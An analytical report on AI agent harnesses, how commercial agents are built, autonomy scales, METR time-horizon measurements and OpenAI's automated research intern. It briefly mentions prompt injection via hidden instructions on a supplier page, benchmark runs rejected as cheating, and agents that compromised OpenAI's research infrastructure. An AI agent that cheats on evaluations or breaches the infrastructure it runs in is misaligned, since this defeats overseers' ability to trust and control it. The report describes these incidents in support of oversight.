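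A limit learned in training is also less reliable than one in code. A model that respected a spending limit on 99.9% of orders would break it about ten times in 10,000. An attacker could search for those cases, perhaps by hiding instructions on a supplier's web page. Code that adds up the payments enforces the limit every time, if it is written correctly and the agent has no other way to pay.

Rules also change faster than a model's parameters. When an employee leaves, the firm has to remove that person's access the same day and cannot wait for the next training run. Rules differ between firms too. Thousands of firms may use the same model, each with its own budget and list of approved suppliers.

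Sang and colleagues include identity and tracing in AgentOps. They consider tracing an agent harder than monitoring ordinary software because the record has to help people reconstruct why the agent made a decision. Even Jha and colleagues, who let the agents in a team organise themselves, have the harness enforce each agent's token allowance.

Better models could still change how strict the controls are. A firm might raise a reliable agent's limit from $500 to $50,000, as it would for a trusted employee. A second model could review unusual purchases, but it would have to be separate from the purchasing agent to count as an independent check. A more capable agent may also need tighter limits in some places, as the audio CAPTCHA case shows. External controls are also not enough by themselves. A spending limit does not prevent a bad purchase below it, and a record is of little use if nobody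 reads it.

### Whether the harness will disappear

The claim that harnesses will disappear is most convincing for code that tells the model what to do next. Strong models already gain little from code that controls their search, and the experiments with Kimi K2.5 and s³ suggest that the division of work among agents is also moving from code into the model.

But removing the assigned roles from a team did not remove its harness. In s³, the harness still delivers messages, wakes idle agents and shares a server among them. It also interrupts each agent after at most 1,024 tokens so that none holds up the others, and its prompt suggests useful kinds of messages. Sang and colleagues predicted that, for collaboration, the code would schedule work and carry messages instead of assigning roles, which is close to what s³ does apart from the suggestions in its prompt. Their view that the harness changes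 from compensating for the model to supporting it fits this evidence better than the idea that the harness disappears.

Models will probably take over this work unevenly, because companies will keep using weaker, cheaper models alongside the best ones. GPT-5.4-mini gained more from a harness than Gemini 3.5 Flash did. For a routine job, a small model with a good harness may cost less than a large model without one, so code that the leading models no longer need could stay in use for years around smaller ones.

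The amount of code around an agent is a poor measure of how far this change has gone, since a harness could grow while making fewer of the decisions. Removing one part at a time and seeing what is lost is more informative. If the part was making up for a weakness in the model, scores on ordinary tasks should fall. Removing a spending limit might leave every score unchanged or even raise some, because most benchmarks give no credit for blocking a purchase.

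## How agents in commercial use are built

Most makers of coding agents now let the model choose its own steps. Many other businesses still fix the steps in code, even when they use the same models. The difference has more to do with how easily people can check the results than with how well models plan.

### The history of coding agents

AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two open-source programs from spring 2023, gave a language model a goal and let it choose every step. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, calls this "premature autonomy" and points out that a model that gets 95% of steps right will finish a 20-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). This calculation assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail, so it underestimates how often agents succeed if they can recover from errors.

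In McAteer's account, developers then retreated to editors such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, in which the programmer decides what to do next and the model speeds up the work. Copilot was already available, having launched in 2021. The first version of Devin, a coding agent, was again designed to work fully autonomously, and it succeeded about 15% of the time in a test by the research lab Answer.AI.

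Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. It worked in a terminal, where the model could edit files and run commands, and permission rules replaced human approval of every change. McAteer argues that it succeeded because models had become reliable enough for the kind of loop that had failed two years earlier. He thinks models' abilities caught up with what harnesses required of them at about this time. This is plausible but would be hard to test, because nobody has measured either the abilities or the requirements over time.

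Two of McAteer's supporting facts need qualifying. He writes that Claude Code reached about $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months. Anthropic counts those six months from the product's public release to November 2025, which was about nine months after the preview. He bases his conclusion that "half the agent is the harness" on an early version of Harness-Bench, in which scores differed by 23.8 points between harnesses. In the October version, the gap was less than ten points for nine of the ten models.

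Even when the model controls the loop, people usually don't leave it alone for long. According to Latent Space, Anthropic's usage data show that the median turn in Claude Code lasts around 45 seconds. New users approve the agent's actions automatically about 20% of the time, and experienced users more than half the time, although experienced users also interrupt it almost twice as often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that models can already work with more autonomy than people give them.

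Anthropic's engineers give their agents more freedom. The programmer Simon Willison reported in July 2026 that the Claude Code team gets 65% of its product changes from Claude Tag, an agent that works in the chat program Slack. People still review critical changes.

### Parts that developers removed and added

McAteer describes a cycle in which companies train a model inside a harness, the model learns to do some of the harness's work, and engineers delete the parts that did it. His main example is a large cut to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends to the model. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) confirms that the company removed over 80% of the prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests.

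The old prompt told the model to write no code comments by default and to keep any comment to one short line. That rule was wrong for some complex code, but without it older models often wrote incorrect comments. The new prompt tells the model to match the style of the surrounding code. Anthropic also stopped giving the newest models examples of tool use, because the examples made the models explore fewer possibilities.

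Some of the deleted text was only moved. Instructions for reviewing and checking code went into separate files that the model can open when it needs them, and duplicate advice about tools now appears only in the tools' own descriptions. People still write the instructions in the separate files, but the model now decides when to read them.

Developers do not always shorten an agent's instructions much for a new model. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compares Claude Code's instructions before and after Anthropic adapted them to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system prompt went from 188 lines to 169, and the tool descriptions from 869 to 851.

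An engineer at Anthropic tested such deletions on a harness for building whole applications. One agent expanded a short request into a specification, a second wrote the program in "sprints" of one feature each, and a third clicked through the program to look for bugs. The engineer first cut the harness drastically, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which missing part was responsible. The engineer then removed one part at a time.

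The sprints were no longer necessary with Claude Opus 4.6, which worked on a music production program for over two hours without them. The engineer kept the planning agent, because without it the model built programs with fewer features. The engineer also kept the checking agent, but it now worked only at the end. It found, for example, that the program's record button switched on but recorded nothing. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124. The engineer concluded that a checker is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the model can do reliably alone, which changes with each new model.

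Vercel's agent for answering employees' questions about company data improved after engineers removed most of its tools. According to ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025), the engineers replaced 18 specialised tools with one that runs commands (Zhang, Xu and colleagues counted 15 tools before the change and two after), and let Claude Opus 4.5 browse the files that describe the data. The agent then needed 42% fewer steps. The model now chooses its own queries, but it still cannot change any records because Vercel gives it read-only access to the data.

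Developers have also added parts for new models. When Claude Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, Anthropic changed the system prompt to make it briefer. McAteer also cites an OpenAI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The score rose to 38.3% after engineers changed the harness to keep the model's earlier reasoning and use compaction.

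Better models can lead developers to build more code around them. Anthropic's hosting service originally ran each agent in a single container, an isolated computing environment, because earlier models could not manage several. As models improved, the single container became a limitation, so engineers built a system that lets one agent work in many. The system starts a container only when the agent needs one, which cut the median wait for the first words of a reply by roughly 60%.

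Customers also build their own layer around a finished agent, which *Harness engineering for coding agent users* calls an outer harness. *Agent Harness Engineering* describes how teams add to this layer after each failure. If an agent runs a destructive command, for example, the team adds a check that blocks it. *A Phased Workflow for Operating LLM-Based Coding Agents* (Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow at the communications company Infobip that divides programming work into four phases. People do most of their reviewing in the early phases, because mistakes in research and planning can compound later, and correcting generated code can make it bloated and fragile.

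The harness can therefore shrink at the company that makes an agent while it grows at the companies that use it. *The best way to define a harness is as a "situated agent"* (2026) predicts that harness development will not slow, because an organisation that has put its own rules and requirements into a harness will find it hard to switch. McAteer expects the parts of the harness that survive to manage people's attention by setting when an agent may interrupt someone and which decisions need approval. Both predictions depend more on what organisations want from agents than on what models can do.

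### Surveys of deployed agents

Outside programming, developers were much more cautious in 2025. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed 306 people who build agents, between April and November 2025. Their main survey results come from 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Respondents could skip questions, so most percentages are based on fewer than 86 answers.

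| Question | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How many steps does the agent take before a person intervenes? | Ten at most in 68% of cases, fewer than five in 47% | 60 survey responses |
| Who sets the sequence of steps? | Developers, for 16 of 20 agents | Interviews |
| Does the team train its model? | No, for 14 of 20 agents | Interviews |
| Do people check the results? | Yes, in 74% of cases | 31 survey responses |
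| How long may a response take? | Minutes or longer in 66% of cases | 53 survey responses |

The number of steps shows how long an agent works unsupervised, but not who planned the work. An agent could choose all eight of its steps itself, while some of the pipelines in the interviews had more than 20 fixed subtasks. The interviews give better evidence on planning. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is necessary, and then identifies risks, so the model decides only how to complete each part. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests.

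The result on training is weak evidence about internalisation, because a company that only writes prompts still benefits from the planning and tool use that the model's maker trained into it. Teams avoided further training because they would have to repeat it whenever they changed models, and only one used a model that had received extra reinforcement learning. Prompts can also stop working after a model upgrade, so one team kept older models running alongside new ones.

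Pan and colleagues found many participants through their own professional networks and events at Berkeley, so the 20 interviews were not a random sample. Even in a random sample, 14 out of 20 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Two co-authors, Zaharia and Davis, had already argued that engineering around models would remain important. The interviews took place when Claude Opus 4.1 and o3 were among the best models available. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed.

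LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* found a similar reluctance to train models. Of 1,340 people who answered a public survey in November and December 2025, 57% had agents in production, and 57% said their organisations did not fine-tune models. Almost two-thirds of respondents worked in technology, and LangChain sells tools to people like them.

The closest successor from 2026 is Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, published in April. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, analysed records of model calls from more than a thousand customers, so its findings don't rely on self-reporting. In March 2026, system prompts made up an estimated 69% of the text that customers' software sent to models. This share is partly due to harnesses resending the same instructions with every call, but it suggests that long system prompts were still common. Datadog also found that 59% of requests to agents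 involved only one service call, and it infers that most agents are single programs instead of teams.

Datadog did not measure how many steps agents take before a person intervenes, so its data can't show whether companies now let them work unsupervised for longer. Companies also disagree on how much supervision agents need. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined 6,003 public workflows for n8n, a tool that connects applications into automated sequences, and found that only a small fraction required explicit human approval. This seems to conflict with the results of Pan and colleagues, but workflows shared online may never have run in a business. People can also check an agent's output even if the code has no approval step.

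### What happened to the four frameworks

Sang and colleagues predicted that existing frameworks would stay important throughout the transition, and named four examples. By December 2026, the makers of two of these frameworks had stopped developing them.

LangChain is doing well, but its main recommendation has changed. *Deep Agents vs LangChain vs LangGraph* (Runkle, 2026) describes the company's three layers of software. The original LangChain appeared in October 2022. LangGraph followed in January 2024 and gives developers control over each step. Deep Agents, released in July 2025, is a ready-made harness with files, memory and subagents. LangChain now advises most developers to start with Deep Agents, in which the model decides what to do next, and to use LangGraph when they need fixed steps.

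Microsoft has put AutoGen into maintenance mode. VentureBeat quotes the company as saying that AutoGen will get bug fixes and security patches but no investment in new features. In February, Microsoft (2026) urged users to move to AutoGen's successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, and has since released version 1.0 of that framework for production use.

Amazon's AgentCore now includes a harness. InfoQ's *The Agent Harness* compares two versions of a finance assistant, one built with that harness and one with LangChain, and examines how much the developer has to operate in each.

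OpenAI's Agent Builder was available for the shortest time. OpenAI launched it on 6 October 2025 (*Introducing AgentKit*, 2025), the same month as the survey by Sang and colleagues. In June 2026, OpenAI added a notice that Agent Builder would no longer be available from 30 November. The company recommends its Agents SDK for workflows that should continue as code, and Workspace Agents in ChatGPT for work that people can describe in ordinary language. ChatKit, part of the same release, remains available, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

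The forecast's claim about frameworks has already failed the test set out earlier, which requires continued development of all four. The broader idea that developers would keep using frameworks has held up better. Datadog found that the share of organisations using one rose from about 9% in early 2025 to almost 18% a year later. Pan and colleagues found a higher share in their survey, 61% of deployed agents, probably because it reached people who were already building agents. But 17 of the 20 teams they interviewed had written their own code instead. These teams wanted to connect agents to internal systems, found the basic loop easy to write, or worked under security rules that banned some outside software.

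### Why businesses keep fixed workflows

Runkle gives the example of software that processes rental applications. A model extracts each applicant's income, credit and rental history. Ordinary code then scores the application against the landlord's criteria, accepts or rejects the clear cases and sends borderline ones to a person. A model could do the scoring too, but code always treats applicants with the same figures the same way.

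Predictability is the reason developers emphasise most. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 38% named technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Teams made their agents more reliable by restricting what they could do. For example, one agent that investigates software failures can read data and write reports but cannot change the live system.

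Fixed steps can also cost less, because an agent in a plain loop normally rereads its growing history with each call. If the first call contains s tokens and each step adds t more, then k calls read a total of

k·s + t·k(k − 1)/2

tokens. With s = 5,000, t = 2,000 and k = 20, the total is 480,000. A pipeline that makes 20 calls but sends only 7,000 relevant tokens each time reads 140,000. Providers charge less for repeated text that they have stored, or cached, but Datadog found that only 28% of calls to models with this feature used it. Cost matters most for cheap, frequent tasks. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said that running a model cost little compared with the doctors or senior engineers whose time it saved.

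A fixed sequence is easier to audit because each step has its own input and output. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a system in which the model directed its own research. Users complained that it missed easily found information, and the developers could not tell whether a bad query, a poor choice of sources or a broken tool was the cause until they added detailed records of each run. Updates were also difficult because a new version could reach an agent in the middle of a job.

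Liability gives businesses another reason to keep people and code in control. Landlords may have to explain why they rejected an applicant, and a written scoring rule explains the decision more clearly than a model's account of its own reasoning. Pan and colleagues found that agents dealing with people outside the company had the tightest restrictions, including mandatory approval of critical steps. The engineers who answered their survey rarely put governance first, but company lawyers might have answered differently.

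Some companies decide step by step what to give to a model, rather than choosing between a pipeline and a free loop. *LLM-Powered Workflow Optimization for Multidisciplinary Software Development* (2026) describes how researchers at Volvo Group mapped a development process as a graph of steps. They automated only the steps that convert information from one form to another, and kept human oversight of the process.

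Better planning alone will not remove these reasons for fixed workflows. Programmers can give an agent more freedom partly because they can compile its code and run tests within minutes. The same tests can provide the reward for reinforcement learning, which makes programming easier to train as well as to check. In contrast, a mistake by an AI agent that handles insurance may be noticed only when a claim loses money or a patient's treatment is late.

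## From single tasks to whole roles

Slow feedback of this kind is normal in a job. For example, a buyer's bad choice of supplier may do no harm until the busy season. Sang and colleagues forecast role-level autonomy for 2025 to 2027. This would require an agent to hold such a job and choose what to do next, but most tests of agents measure something narrower.

### What a role adds to a task

Someone who holds a role chooses what to work on. An experienced buyer, for example, decides which orders to place without being told each morning. The buyer also keeps commitments over weeks, such as a promise to pay a supplier early in return for a discount, and notices problems that nobody asked about, such as boxes that have started to arrive a centimetre too small. Other people can hold the buyer to account. The manager may ask why the firm changed suppliers, and the warehouse will complain if the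 boxes are late.

Published scales of agent autonomy mostly describe supervision instead. In 2025, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington proposed five levels, each named after what the user does:

| User's part | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request while the user directs the work |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the user |
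| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| Approver | Works alone but asks for approval in risky or specified situations |
| Observer | Works alone while the user can watch or shut it down |

A 2023 scale from Google DeepMind, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, has six levels of autonomy: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and fully autonomous agent. It rates performance separately. Both groups treat autonomy as partly a choice by the people who deploy a system, who may reasonably give a capable model less freedom than it could handle.

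Role-level autonomy belongs near the top of the first scale, where the user is an approver or observer. But the scale measures supervision rather than scope, so it cannot identify role-level autonomy. A coding agent that fixes one bug while its user sleeps treats the user as an observer but has only a single task. A purchasing agent that buys all of a firm's boxes has a whole role, even though it might need a manager's approval for every large order and so have less freedom at any given moment.

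### How errors add up

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents seemed to struggle with long sequences of actions more than they lacked the skill for any single step.

The usual explanation is the sum that McAteer applied to AutoGPT, in which 20 steps at 95% each all succeed about 36% of the time. Real agents repair some of their mistakes, though. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, repairs a share r of its mistakes and fails if any mistake remains, it completes n independent steps with probability

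P = (p + (1 − p)·r)ⁿ

The table keeps the 95% and changes only the share of mistakes that the agent repairs. It ignores the extra steps that repairs take.

| Mistakes repaired | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| Half | 60% | 8% | 27 |
| 80% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 95% | 95% | 78% | 277 |

An agent can therefore take on much longer jobs without getting any better at ordinary steps. This makes the finding by Zhu and colleagues, that reinforcement learning over many turns mainly improves recovery, more important than it may have seemed.

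Some mistakes in a role can't be undone. If the agent accepts a supplier's price by email, the firm may be bound by it. Other mistakes go unnoticed, and an agent with persistent memory can carry a wrong belief from its first week into every later order. But the agent also has colleagues, and somebody in the warehouse may point out the mistake. The formula also assumes that every step is equally hard, which is rarely true of real work.

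### METR's time horizon

METR measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete by the time a person would need for them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method behind METR's best-known chart. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human times and uses estimates.

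The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. One way to write it is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which P is one half. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which P is 80%. If b is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

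When tasks are about as long as a model's 50% horizon, success depends heavily on the particular task, rather than being an even chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | When METR's result appeared | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
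| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The figures for the two Claude models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. She gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and warns against taking the estimate literally. Opus 4.6 could do nearly all the tasks in the test, and METR had few tasks long enough to find its limit. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

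METR therefore added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. The table shows about four doublings in a little over 15 months, which roughly matches that rate.

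Older estimates of the doubling time are longer. In January, METR (2026) calculated 196.5 days for its whole series, which starts with models from 2019, and 130.8 days for models since 2023.

### A month of work, on two assumptions

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours and a week is 40, so the horizon has to grow by a factor of 4.2. That takes log₂(4.2), or about 2.06, doublings. Counting from METR's update of 20 November 2026:

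- If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a month after 7.4 months, in early July 2027.
- If it doubles every 196.5 days, it reaches a month after 405 days, at the end of December 2027.

Both dates are for a 50% success rate. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is when b is 1, reaching a month of work at 80% reliability takes two more doublings. That would add seven months at the fast rate and 13 at the slow one.

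The starting horizon is uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which changed the doubling time by at most 10%. But if METR's human times are all too long or all too short by as much as individual people's times vary, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would move both dates by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one. METR's averages also leave out people who gave up, and counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

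Some apparent successes are also false. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites METR's finding that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes. METR reviews suspicious runs for cheating before it publishes a horizon, but the problem is worst on the longest tasks, of which METR has the fewest.

The harness also affects the result. METR tries a model on a small set of development tasks, chooses a suitable harness (Claude Code, Codex or one of its own), and then measures the model on a separate set. Using a separate set guards against lucky choices, a precaution Yao and colleagues also took. The measured horizon therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and better harnesses may account for part of the rise.

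METR's own cautions about its time horizon are the most relevant to whole roles. The horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long an agent can work unattended, and agents usually finish several times faster. It is closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time than an experienced employee, because nobody in the test knows the project beforehand. Horizons in other fields have grown at similar rates but from very different levels. METR's tasks are also "cleaner" than paid work, which tends to involve other people and goals that no program can score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, similarly cautions that its evidence that AI progress has sped up comes mainly from programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and provide rewards for training.

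METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them among themselves. By that rule, much of a buyer's month consists of hundreds of short tasks rather than one long one, and current agents could probably do most of them. The hard part of the job is choosing among these tasks and remembering how they affect one another, and an agent could reach a time horizon of a month without having practised either.

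### Tests closer to jobs

METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, however. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. That bar seems to be lower than METR's standard for evaluations it would use.

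Epoch AI took the tasks for another test from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of combined benchmark results. One small organisation's tasks can't represent office work in general, but the graders knew what they needed from the work, which is rare in benchmarks.

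Two larger tests from 2025 gave very different impressions of how close agents were to doing professional work. For GDPval, OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. When the test launched in September 2025, the best model matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. In December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did so in about 71%. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, used 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Graders judged whether a reasonable client would accept the work. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

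Much of the gap comes from what each test required. GDPval supplied the instructions and reference files and asked for a document, spreadsheet or similar product. The freelance projects were often much larger, and many needed several kinds of media to fit together. A single broken file could make the whole delivery useless. All of these scores are at least a year old, so they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. In both tests, someone had already decided what the work was before the model started.

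In Vending-Bench, a business simulation that the company Andon Labs released in February 2025, an agent runs a vending machine for months of simulated time. It writes to suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. The best models made a profit on average, and the best average was higher than a human tester's result. But every model failed badly in some runs, and agents rarely recovered once they went wrong. For example, an agent might misread a delivery date, conclude that its stock had gone missing and spend the rest of the simulation on complaints instead of sales.

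Those models were much weaker than today's, but the pattern shows that a role can test an agent in ways a single task does not. Each order was easy, and the damage came from one wrong belief that the agent kept acting on. Averaging across runs can hide such failures, because a few very profitable runs can make up for several bankruptcies, while a firm that employs one purchasing agent gets only one run.

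### OpenAI's automated research intern

The best-documented attempt to automate something like a role is at OpenAI. In autumn 2025, the company set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met this goal. It defines the intern as a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

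An earlier account of the goal sounds more ambitious. A summary of Will Douglas Heaven's article *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* describes a system that could tackle tasks of a few days "independently". The announcement of success instead uses the phrase "under human direction", which implies less autonomy. The word "independently" is secondhand, though, so OpenAI may not have changed its goal.

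#### Agent hours and human hours

OpenAI's post confirms a figure widely reported in the press. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, with a workday counted as eight hours. Until June, total agent time had been lower than total human time.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this into 24.8 agent-hours for every eight human hours. A researcher who ran four agents side by side for a little over six hours each would reach that total. The figure measures how long the agents ran, so an agent that spends an hour repeating a failed command adds as much as one that finds a bug. Fortune (2026) reported it as more than three days of "research output" per human day, which the data do not support.

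The human side of the ratio also needs care, because OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Use also varied widely, with the median researcher using more than $600 of model time a day at list prices and the top tenth using more than $7,000.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six kinds of work: deciding what to do, designing it, building it, running it, analysing the results and communicating them. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the output.

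The post's closest example of agents taking over a whole function is technical help. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. However, researchers still had to bring their broken experiments to an agent.

#### Success on the longest tasks

OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether other agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the latest six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also excluded all tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the published success rates are too high if agents fail more often on those tasks.

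Four to eight hours is at most one working day, but the definition of the intern includes tasks that take a few days. We can therefore learn little from the intervention rate about the longest tasks the intern is supposed to do.

OpenAI published a follow-up on 18 November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), it gave success rates for work that agents finished without anyone stepping in:

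| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agent time had meanwhile risen to 5.7 workdays per researcher. The agents may have improved less than the table suggests, because researchers also changed which tasks they handed over and may have become better at choosing suitable ones. Results differed greatly by type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models.

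These figures also show the limits of the calculation for independent steps. If the rate of unrepaired mistakes were the same on every task, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so 46% would fall to 21%, but it fell only to 35%. Some tasks are probably easy for agents at any length and others nearly impossible, as METR found with GPT-5. Researchers may also have delegated long tasks only when they looked promising.

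#### Why the benchmark horizon is so much longer

Fitting METR's curve to the two October figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The curve is very rough because it rests on only two points, and the 80% figure lies well outside them. Still, rounding can't explain the large gap between these results and GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week on METR's tasks.

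Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes this comparison in more detail with data from OpenAI and Google. He estimates that horizons at 80% success based on METR's data are 33 times as long as those for the same models inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

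Naam derived his benchmark figures from the models' scores on Epoch's index instead of using METR's measurements of each model, and this adds another source of error. METR's tasks also differ from the internal ones in ways that have little to do with a model's skill. They come with complete instructions and a program that can check for success. A researcher may ask an agent for something that is vague or turns out to be impossible, and the agent then fails at a task that no person could have finished either. So the internal figures probably understate what the models can do with a well-posed problem, but they are a better guide to what happens when somebody delegates ordinary work, which makes up most of a role.

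#### Who decides what to work on

According to OpenAI, its staff still choose what to research and which ideas and results to follow up, and they make the decisions about scaling, pausing and deployment. On the scale of user roles, the intern fits best between collaborator and consultant. It can lead the work on a task it has been given, but on longer tasks it usually needs someone to step in.

OpenAI also reduced its agents' freedom that summer. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that ran their training environments and later restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. This shows that a developer can reduce models' permitted autonomy while their capability stays the same.

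In the November follow-up, researchers still criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said that the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed had come from people, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. If that researcher is right, agents could begin to influence what OpenAI works on well before anyone formally makes them responsible for it.

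Anthropic uses a measure that sounds closer to a role, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads". Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic estimates that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. In one of its examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested it and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair. Claude had substantial autonomy within that task, but the engineer's approval was still part of the process.

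#### A company grading itself

Gear Live (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and judged whether it had been met. The company had reasons to announce success. Its chief executive had publicly named a target month, and it now has a further target of an automated researcher by March 2028. Its staff are not neutral either. In July, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told the journalist Stephanie Palazzolo that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

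The post includes evidence that weakens OpenAI's case, such as the intervention rate and the small share of planning, which makes it more believable than a bare announcement. But the milestone is easy to pass because its definition sets no success rate and no limit on human help. A system that completed a few such tasks with frequent guidance could arguably meet it.

An outside evaluator could settle much of this by randomly sampling the multi-day tasks that researchers delegated to agents, including the abandoned ones, and recording how many the agents finished and how much help they needed. Evidence that agents fill a whole role would have to come from different records, such as a list of problems they found and fixed before anyone asked.

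## How dated forecasts of agent stages have fared

People who forecast stages of agent development usually grade their own predictions, as OpenAI did with its research intern forecast, and many have a product to sell or a reputation to protect. Their grades are easier to trust if the forecasters follow a few rules.

The most basic rule for checking a forecast is to keep its original wording and due date. In 2025, the software company Citrix published a roadmap with seven phases of AI use at work. Citrix (2026) replaced it with seven different stages, which describe what the worker does instead of what the AI does. The new version may be clearer, but the old forecast is now harder to check. Readers also need to know when a forecast appeared. On the IBM page *Assistant, collaborator, fully autonomous*, Dutta and Stryker divide the near future of business software into three eras, the first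 running from "current" to 2026. The page has no date, so readers cannot tell how much of that era was a prediction.

Forecasts of capability and adoption need to be graded separately. Brian Madden, who wrote both Citrix roadmaps, thinks everything in the new one may be technically possible by the end of 2027, but he expects it to be many years before every worker works that way.

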